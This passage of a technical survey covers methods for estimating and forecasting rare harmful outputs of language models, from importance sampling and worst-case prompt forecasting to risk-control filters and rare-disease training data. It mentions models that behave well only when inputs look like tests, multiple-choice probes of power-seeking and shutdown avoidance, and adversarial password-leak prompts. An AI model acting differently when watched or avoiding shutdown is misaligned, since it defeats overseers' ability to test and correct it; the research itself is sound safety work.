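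The original model writes every token, and the estimate is unbiased whatever rule the software uses to group the responses, though a poor rule makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues group responses using the model's internal activity, so the tester needs access to that activity but doesn't have to train anything. The same responses also give an unbiased estimate if the tester later changes the definition of the event or its severity threshold. That estimate can be imprecise, however, if the new definition covers responses that the software treated as ordinary and mostly dropped. A substitute chosen for one kind of harm may rarely produce another.

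### Rare outputs over a distribution of inputs

The methods so far estimate a rate for one prompt at a time, and that rate can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. They checked 100 requests by plain sampling, with 100 tries each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the rewrites with the highest estimates. A tester who measures one wording precisely may therefore learn little about how the model responds to the same request from other users. (Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among untested prompts, which is a separate problem.)

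Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, put the randomness in the input instead. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, they defined a task called low-probability estimation. The tester receives a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a target output t, and must estimate

P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D.

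The model always gives its most probable next token, so the same input produces the same output. In the experiments, t was a single token and D was one of eight simple distributions, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code ending in a colon. The models were small transformers with one, two or four layers.

Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities of output tokens. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would find even the most common targets less than once on average.

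Researchers have compared two families of methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare target output. Importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target, sample them more often and reweight the results to correct for this. One such method adjusts the probability of each input token separately, while another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can account for combinations of tokens. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the target, so it doesn't need to find an input that does.

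The simpler of the two extrapolation methods fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The better method splits each recorded activity pattern into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded patterns would give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works well only if the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

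Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average. The random walk did better on larger models, and the token-by-token method did better on smaller ones. The bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

This ranking depends partly on how errors are scored. Wu and Hilton used

true/estimate − ln(true/estimate) − 1,

which gives 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester in a real application would not have those probabilities. They also point out that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest targets because it finds no input that produces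 them.

The paper proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. It also introduces a new method that works on the model's internal activity and approaches the rare event through a series of easier thresholds. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of five thresholds, the combined probability is 10⁻⁵. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the extrapolation method that recombines activity patterns could score best, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may suit a test for catastrophes, but elsewhere it could waste effort on false alarms.

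ARC remains interested in extrapolation, even though it performed worse, because finding an example of an output can be much harder than estimating its probability. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible with known methods, but treating the codes as random immediately gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test could be similarly difficult, since testers might never find an input that shows how it would behave in deployment. Developers might also be able to train a model directly to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output.

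It is hard to know when independence is a safe assumption. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active together, each of which is active 1% of the time. The probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but 1% if they always occur together. According to the article, ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. Wu and Hilton point out that single tokens and random words are also far from realistic harms, which usually involve long responses or several actions.

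### When judge errors outnumber real cases

All these methods need something to decide whether a response is harmful, and at low rates its mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is harmful, and that a judge catches every harmful response but wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. A million responses contain 100 real cases and produce about 1,000 false alarms, or ten for every real case. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the general relation, which *Noisy but Valid* applies to setting a threshold for a safety test:

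observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate,

where FPR is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags and TPR is the share of harmful responses that it catches. In the example, the observed rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. More sampling only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

False alarms also distort estimates from importance sampling. In the earlier example, about 250 of the 500 responses drawn from the substitute are harmless. Each of these has an average weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a harmful response. The judge has a 22% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them, and a single false alarm of average weight adds 0.4 percentage points to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate.

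The StrongREJECT judge was probably much more accurate than the hypothetical one, at least on some models. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, almost every prompt would have produced a flag within 10,000 tries, but only 17.9% did for Olmo-3-7B. If its error rate was the same on every prompt, it wrongly flagged fewer than about 2 in 100,000 harmless responses from that model. The rate could be higher for models that give more vague or partly helpful answers, since plain refusals are easier to judge. Angell and colleagues list judge error as a limitation and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful outputs that a judge misses.

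One response is to measure the judge's errors against human labels and correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* estimates both of the judge's error rates from a small set of human-labelled responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few reliable labels with many cheap ones from the judge to estimate a failure rate corrected for the judge's errors. It can also use separate error rates for different kinds of input.

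These corrections are useful for common failures, but rare ones require far more labelled data. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01% and the judge wrongly flags 0.10% of harmless responses. If the tester estimates that false-positive rate at 0.09%, the corrected failure rate is 0.02%, double the true rate. To keep that error to about 10% of the failure rate, the tester would need around 10 million human-labelled harmless responses. A random set of 1,000 labelled responses would contain only 0.1 harmful ones on average, too few to measure what share of them the judge misses.

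Auditing the flagged responses takes much less work. In the example with a million responses, people would have to read about 1,100 of them to remove all the false alarms. With importance sampling they would read only about 250, starting with those of the greatest weight. But this audit doesn't find the harmful responses that the judge misses. If the judge catches only half, about 50 remain among nearly a million unflagged responses. Reading 3,000 of those at random and finding nothing would put the rate of missed cases below 0.1%, which is ten times the total rate the tester is trying to measure.

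Stricter or more detailed labels can also reduce false alarms. The StrongREJECT judge scores responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted any score of 0.75 or higher as harmful. One response that scored 0.75 gave only general steps for making a false passport. Reporting the share of responses that meet each threshold would show how much of the total depends on borderline cases. For flattery and invented facts, the researchers counted a response only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the fault and coherence, which keeps garbled text out of the count.

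A severity scale can help even when false alarms outnumber real cases. If ten false alarms each have a severity of 1 and one real case has a severity of 1,000, the false alarms contribute about 1% of the total severity. The scale must reflect how much worse one harm is than another. The StrongREJECT scale instead measures how fully a response helps with the request, so complete instructions for a petty fraud and for a deadly attack could both score 1.

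The most reliable method is to define the failure so that software can check for it, as Reichherzer and colleagues did for insecure code with a parser and executable tests. No such check exists for dangerous advice. Wu and Hilton suggest defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not meet the definition by accident. ARC's proposal likewise assumes a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger. ARC says it does not yet know how to build one.

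## Can small tests forecast the worst case in deployment?

A small test can often forecast the risk from the most dangerous prompt in a set a hundred times larger to within about a factor of ten. But the test must contain the same kinds of prompt as the larger set, because the forecast can be far too low if a rare, dangerous kind is missing.

Jones and colleagues start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behavior being tested for. This probability can differ a hundredfold between two prompts that both get safe responses almost every time. They use the pattern among the riskiest test prompts to estimate how high the probability will get in a larger set, much as hydrologists use a few decades of rainfall data to estimate the size of a 100-year flood.

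### Extending a line beyond the test

The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival S of each, meaning the share of all prompts that score higher. For the i-th highest score, this is about i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
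5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in deployment.

The last step works because the highest of n scores should be close to the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Putting 1/n into the line gives

log(1/n) = aψ + b

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b) / a.

The paper has log n − b in the last line, which appears to be a sign error. Reversing step 2 turns the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

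Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 test prompts each have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 each have a probability of at least 10⁻³. A line through these two points gives the last three rows of the table.

| Rarity of prompt | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.56% |
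| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

Each tenfold increase in rarity cuts −log p by a quarter. The line has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. With the sign as printed, the forecast at a rarity of 1 in 100,000 would be 98.6% instead of 2.1%. Extending a line through log p would give 1,000% at 1 in 10 million. The double logarithm prevents forecasts above 100% because every score corresponds to a probability below 1.

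The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail in which log S falls in a straight line. Trying more prompts resembles a longer search for a high probability, so Jones and colleagues expect this shape by analogy with language-model training, where the loss falls predictably as computation grows. The analogy is loose, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

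The same line gives the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level. In the example, about one prompt in 100 billion would draw the behaviour at least half the time. Developers can also combine the forecast probabilities to estimate the chance that at least one reply in the deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to draw a harmful reply.

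### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. The researchers calculated the probability p that each of four models would reply with a specific sentence containing the answer. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution to the values of −log p for all the prompts used in each forecast.

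The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of 10 and 2 means a factor of 100.

| Test prompts | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| All sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The line's overall error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, some of the rest must have been very far off. The line underestimated the true value, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. It also improved with more test prompts, while the log-normal fit hardly did. The log-normal fit is a bell curve fitted to all the scores, so it mostly reflects ordinary prompts, and adding more of these reveals little about the riskiest ones.

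The two methods differed more in forecasting how often prompts exceed a given elicitation probability. On average, the line was off by a factor of about 6 and the log-normal fit by a factor of about 4,500.

The probability of one sentence is a poor measure of danger, because a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies to each prompt and counted any that contained a key term. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. Part of this improvement probably comes from the higher probabilities, since a forecast of 30% can be too low by a factor of 3.3 at most. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would elicit a key term more than half the time.

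The method also worked for behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. They then gave the same model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had made the model choose such an answer more than half the time, the method's forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 1.9 for the log-normal fit. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does when it can act.

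A harder test was whether the forecasts could help testers decide how to spend a fixed budget. Testers could generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and wanted the option that would find the more dangerous prompt. Following the forecasts led to the right choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, following the forecasts was right 79% of the time.

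Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates of the chance of any harmful reply. If F is the share of prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

If 99.9% of prompts are at or below 10%, for example, a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one above 10%. The researchers used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. With 25 rewordings of each request split at random, nearly every request would also have had versions in both sets.

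### Why the line can miss

The forecast depends on only ten points, and small errors in them grow as the line extends. In the worked example, if the true 1-in-1,000 probability is half or twice the measured 0.1%, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 becomes 0.6% or 5.9% instead of 2.1%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the line steadier, but another random test set would still give a different line. Jones and colleagues averaged over many random test sets, which roughly halved the error, measured in powers of ten, in their forecasts of how often prompts exceed a threshold. A developer with only one small test set can't do this.

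Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate this noise from errors that depend on the model. The formula i/(m + 1) also introduces a bias. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but the average on a log scale is about 1 in 1,780. The line therefore tends to rise too fast, making forecasts too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Other formulas for the ranks can remove the bias but not the random variation.

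The true tail may also be curved. The forecast is too low if scores beyond the test rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off.

The most worrying errors occur when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The line would then be fitted only to the other prompts, so it might forecast a worst case of 2% when the true figure is 50%. A better formula can't solve this if the model's behaviour on common prompts can't be used to predict its behaviour on the rare ones.

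Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages from real users in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. Jones and colleagues generated their prompts with one model following one set of instructions, so those prompts were probably more uniform than messages from real users. Results on generated prompts may therefore overstate how reliable the method is in practice.

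### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model to fit the line. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far the highest deployment scores fall from it, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error.

This method was tried on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. Adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Training this way reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6.

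Minimising forecast error can also make a model more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, training can raise the risk of ordinary prompts until the forecast line reaches the worst ones. This happened in a version without safeguards, where the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a prompt's score. With this restriction, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as under direct safety training.

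A gentler version, meant to change the model as little as possible, improved forecasts for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic WildChat prompts and reduced total squared error by a factor of 3.2. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the main method improved forecasts of an agent's worst performance by a factor of 14. Training the agent only to perform better improved them by a factor of 15, so the special loss isn't always necessary.

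A low risk score may not mean that the model is safe. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so training could have moved the leak to a later one. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each of three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, while the forecast-trained and safety-trained versions never did. This is reassuring for one game, but dangerous advice is much harder to recognise than a leaked password. Forecast training also requires scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, so it saves effort only if developers later need many forecasts from small tests.

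### When real prompts differ from the test

Most of these tests so far drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source. Real users may ask about different things, and attackers adapt to whatever the model refuses. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated such a mismatch by testing the password model only on the mildest family of attacks and deploying it against the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but required examples of the deployment prompts.

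They also prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by the usual measures and still have very different worst cases. Suppose real use matches the test, except that one prompt in ten million uses a new attack that always works. The KL divergence from test prompts to real prompts is only about 0.0000001 nats, but at 2.5 billion prompts a day, the attack would succeed about 250 times daily.

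Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real conversations. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays past conversations with a new model before its release, counts the unwanted behaviour to forecast how often it will occur in use, and compares the forecast with what happens after release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the study covered four GPT-5-series models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at any data on its use, so this is a much stronger check than splitting one set of prompts in two.

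*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts from simulated deployment with simpler forecasts, for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation had a smaller error than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases, and than a test using difficult prompts in all 4. A blog summary, The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with some errors of about a factor of 10. It also reports more mixed results across all behaviours, which would make sense if many rates barely changed, since the previous model's rate would then already be a good forecast.

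These checks concern the average rate of a behaviour, not the worst prompt. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had tested one model and none had shown a given behaviour, its rate could still be as high as about 2.3 in a million (the 95% upper confidence bound). At 2.5 billion prompts a day, that rate would produce nearly 5,800 cases.

Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, so OpenAI also tested public ones. It had five models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the five, graded all the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compared the results with estimated rates in actual use. OpenAI warns that older conversations may miss failures that arise from newer uses.

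Developers could combine replaying conversations with extending a line, since the two methods solve different problems. They would estimate elicitation probabilities for a sample of recent real conversations, then extend the line from the riskiest conversations. The forecast would still miss attacks that people invent after the release.

### Adding severity to the forecast

The forecast doesn't account for severity, so a 2% chance of an insult counts the same as a 2% chance of usable weapon instructions. One remedy is to count events separately at several severity levels, as *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) does for language model errors. The table gives counts for two of its models, scaled to a million queries.

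| Severity at or above | Mistral Small 4 (119B) | Mistral Small (24B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 154,693 | 146,037 |
| 2.5 | 17,272 | 11,503 |
| 3.0 | 5,507 | 3,501 |
| 3.5 | 2,503 | 750 |
| 4.0 | 250 | 0 |

The models make errors of 1.5 or above at nearly the same rate, but the larger one makes over three times as many at 3.5 or above. These figures are counts from about 4,000 queries per model, scaled to a rate per million, rather than forecasts. The 250 in the last row therefore represents a single answer, and the 0 beside it is consistent with a rate of up to about 750 per million. To forecast, developers could define a separate behaviour for each severity level and extend a line for each, if they can recognise the levels reliably.

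### Controlling the tail with a cutoff

Developers can also filter a model's replies to keep the average severity of the worst ones below a limit. Chen and colleagues do this with conformal risk control, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. They set only the threshold on an automatic harm score and leave the model unchanged.

The developer first draws a random sample of prompts and generates several replies to each. People rate the harm of every reply, and software gives it an automatic score. For each possible cutoff λ, the developer keeps only the replies that score below λ and records the worst human rating among those that remain for each prompt. Raising the cutoff lets in more replies, so this worst rating can only rise or stay the same. The developer then calculates the CVaR of these ratings across the prompts and chooses the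 highest cutoff at which, for it and every lower cutoff,

estimated CVaR + 1.645 · σ/√n ≤ α.

Here α is the chosen limit, n is the number of prompts, σ measures the variability of the estimate, and 1.645 gives 95% confidence. In use, the software generates replies until one scores below the cutoff. If a quarter of the replies to a prompt pass, this takes four tries on average.

The method guarantees, with about 95% confidence over the choice of calibration prompts, that the CVaR of the human ratings is at most α. The automatic score doesn't have to be accurate, because the human ratings determine the cutoff, but a poor score makes the filter reject more good replies, which takes more computation. The guarantee requires that new prompts be drawn independently from the same population as the calibration prompts, and that the ratings have a known maximum. The proof also assumes that the ratings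 vary continuously, and the 95% figure becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows.

Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold for any sample size, but these are more cautious. With 6,000 prompts, the simplest one assigns the maximum rating to the worst 1.75%. On a scale from 0 to 1, this alone contributes 0.175 to the average of the worst 10%, so this version cannot certify a limit below 0.175.

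In the experiments, the filter kept the CVaR of toxicity in replies by Llama 2, an open language model, below the chosen limits. The "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier, and the automatic scores from a deliberately biased copy of it. The experiments therefore show that the procedure works when the two scores disagree, but not how it performs with real raters, whose judgements may vary more.

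The guarantee is also much weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary toxicity. A limit of 0.15 on the average of the worst 10% would allow 1.5% of prompts, or 15,000 in every million, to receive a reply with the maximum rating. Developers could apply the limit to the worst one in a million instead, but they would need human ratings for many millions of prompts. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who searches for prompts that get past the filter, because those prompts are not a random sample from the calibration population.

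## Can data or prompts put rare outcomes back?

Extra data on rare severe cases can teach a model what they look like, and a prompt can draw out answers that tuning has made unlikely. But neither by itself makes the model produce those cases at a realistic rate, so developers who want that also need to correct the frequency. The simplest correction works only if the added cases resemble real ones.

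### Adding severe cases

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, and 100 of them are severe. Developers can raise the severe share of the training data from 1% to 20% by repeating each severe record about 25 times, which is called oversampling. They can get the same share by undersampling, which here means keeping all 100 severe records but only 400 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Or they can leave the data alone and change the loss to

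L = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ log q(xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. A model that can represent any distribution minimises this loss by giving each outcome a probability proportional to its frequency times its weight. A weight of 25 therefore has the same effect as 25 copies. Weights can also rise with severity, for example from 5 for a hospital stay to 50 for a death.

All three methods give errors on severe cases more weight in the average loss. This could help small models in particular, since Gu and colleagues found that they retain some facts only when those facts make up a large enough share of the data. But repeating a hundred patients' records 25 times adds no new patients, and the model may memorise those records instead of learning what severe illness is like in general. Undersampling avoids the repetition but throws away 96% of the ordinary records.

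### Restoring the base rate

A model trained on the enriched data learns that one patient in five is severely ill. Bayes' rule shows how to undo this. For a patient with features x,

odds of severe illness = [P(x | severe) / P(x | ordinary)] × [P(severe) / P(ordinary)].

Random oversampling leaves the first ratio unchanged because it repeats the same severe cases. It raises the second ratio from 1/99 to 1/4, a factor of 24.75. Dividing the learned odds by 24.75 therefore restores the correct odds.

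| Probability learned from enriched data | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 26.7% |
| 99% | 80% |

The same factor corrects the output of a model that generates patient records. If the model generates 1,000 records, about 200 will be severe. Keeping all 800 ordinary records and a random 1 in 24.75 of the severe ones leaves about 8 severe records out of 808, or 1%. For estimating an average, such as the cost of care, keeping all 200 severe records and weighting each by 1/24.75, as in importance sampling, works better. A model that matched the original data would have produced only about 10 severe records in 1,000, so the weighted sample gives more precise estimates of what happens to severely ill patients.

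*Tipping the Balance* (2026), which examines models that predict clinical risks, cites simulations in which oversampling and undersampling without the correction made the predicted probabilities of rare outcomes much too high. The researchers who ran the simulations concluded that rarity in the data is not a problem in itself.

The correction is exact only if the enriched severe cases have the same mix of features as real ones. SMOTE, a popular method, breaks this condition by creating new cases part-way between existing ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) used it to raise the rare class to half of the training data for models built from decision trees, then applied the correction. The calibration error, which measures the gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Fitting a curve from predicted to observed frequencies, using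 data held out from training, did work. For severe events, this requires enough real severe cases to hold some back.

Interpolating between existing cases can produce misleading examples. Averaging a day when one city floods with a day when another city floods gives a day of moderate rain in both, which may never happen. Interpolation also cannot produce a storm larger than the largest in the data.

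Real cases can also violate the condition. If developers take the extra severe records from a specialist hospital, dividing by 24.75 would give the right number of severe patients, but probably too many with unusual complications.

### Events that the data lack

Reweighting can't add a kind of event that never appears in the data, because there are no examples to weight more heavily. Rewording existing records has the same limit. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, survey ways to generate messages and conversations between patients and medical staff. They warn that paraphrasing text or adding noise to it can only vary what the original data contain.

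Events missing from the data have to come from another source of knowledge. In what Apartsin and Aperstein call scenario-driven generation, developers define the range of patients and situations in advance, including rare and dangerous ones, and a language model writes up each one using medical facts from records, guidelines or experts. The data then cover whatever the developers listed, though building and checking the list takes a lot of work.

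Other methods leave more to the model, such as having two copies of it play a patient and a doctor. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that such conversations may drift towards easy cases. A model that checks the results may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote them. Most of the studies they survey tested their systems on further synthetic text, which could hide both problems.

### Rare-disease models

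The largest recent tests of this approach are in medicine. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 149,341 texts about rare diseases. The training data consisted of 48,852 hospital records, 30,101 published case reports, 34,666 synthetic cases, and medical texts and guidelines. On 283 records from hospitals that had not supplied training data, the model's first suggested diagnosis was correct in 71.9% of cases, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.

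This result doesn't show whether the synthetic cases helped. Yang and colleagues measured the gain from each stage of training, but they used all four kinds of text together in the first stage.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the synthetic cases separately in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. They trained RaDaR, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 49,170 real case reports and 104,666 synthetic cases, which other language models wrote from databases that link diseases to symptoms. They then used DPO on about 14,000 preference pairs. RaDaR included the correct disease among its five suggestions for 42.5% of cases described only by their early signs, compared with 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters.

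For the separate test, they trained versions of a smaller model on different data. The version trained only on real cases scored 37.6%, and the one trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.1%. Adding synthetic cases to the real ones raised accuracy most for the diseases with the least real data, by 7.3 percentage points. Real cases covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and the synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%.

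This is good evidence that synthetic cases can fill gaps in the data. It doesn't show that a synthetic case is as useful as a real one, because the full synthetic set was about twice as large as the real one. Adding more synthetic cases also had diminishing returns. Accuracy rose roughly with the number of cases per disease to the power 0.082, so going from 1 to 30 cases improved it by about a third in relative terms. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases remained absent from the training data because the databases don't describe their symptoms.

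Chen and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, which 76 doctors completed. Each doctor diagnosed five cases, using internet search either alone or with RaDaR. Doctors with RaDaR were right 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. But they were also more confident when they were wrong, giving a high or very high confidence rating to 65.9% of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the other group.

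None of these results shows that a model would generate patients with diseases at realistic frequencies, because the models only had to identify the disease that best explained one patient. The tests also could not penalise a model for suggesting rare diseases too often, because the hospital records came only from patients with a confirmed rare disease, and the main public test set contained at most three cases of each disease, however common it was.

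The synthetic data probably make disease frequencies less realistic. If developers generate 30 cases of every disease, a disease that affects one in 10,000 people is as common in the synthetic data as one that affects one in a million. Equal numbers help a model learn both diseases, but a model that generated patients in those proportions would show the rarer disease 100 times too often relative to the other. Developers could correct this by weighting each disease by its real prevalence, provided they know it and the synthetic patients have a realistic mix of symptoms.

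### Filtering out severe text

Developers often remove toxic, harmful or dishonest text before pretraining, which changes frequencies in the opposite direction. Suppose 1% of texts describe a death, and a filter for disturbing content removes 80% of these texts and 2% of the others. Texts describing a death then make up about 0.2% of what remains. If the filter chose among these texts at random, the base-rate correction could restore their original share. A real filter is more likely to remove the most graphic descriptions, leaving milder ones that don't represent the original set. No later correction can recover a kind of event that the filter removed completely.

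Filtering makes more sense for harmful outputs, but even there it can backfire. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models trained with different amounts of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they were also better at recognising toxicity, and developers could reduce their toxic output more easily after pretraining. The paper attributes this to toxicity becoming less entangled with other features inside the model. It also found signs that, past some point, adding more toxic data can make toxicity harder to reduce.

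The study covered only toxicity, so its results may not carry over to dangerous knowledge. A model learns the words used in insults anyway, but it may be unable to give the steps for making a nerve agent if it has never read them. Filtering might therefore work better for weapons instructions than for insults.

### Asking for several answers at once

Prompts can change a model's output without new training. Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for much of mode collapse, propose verbalized sampling. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, then software draws one answer according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, where the model might give the first a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25.

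Zhang and colleagues reported that creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse with verbalized sampling as with a direct request for one answer. The two prompts differ in two ways, because verbalized sampling asks for several answers and also for their probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared verbalized sampling with asking a model to list every answer it could think of. They measured coverage, the total quality of the distinct answers as a share of the best possible total for that number of answers. The table shows coverage after 50 answers.

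| Prompt | Llama 8B, fixed answers | GPT-4o, fixed answers | Llama 8B, open questions | GPT-4o, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| List all, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The questions with fixed answers include naming a day of the week, and the open ones include telling a joke. Asking for probabilities helped slightly in one case and hurt in the other three, and the original prompt did worst throughout. Most of the gain in variety therefore seems to come from asking for many answers together, but Liu and colleagues found that answer quality declined further down long lists.

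Coverage is the wrong measure for a simulation because it ignores how likely each outcome is. A list that assigns 99% to "recovered" and 1% to "died" has the same coverage as one that assigns 50% to each. But verbalized sampling, unlike a plain list, produces a probability for each outcome, so it could still be useful for simulation if those probabilities were accurate.

### Are the stated probabilities accurate in the tail?

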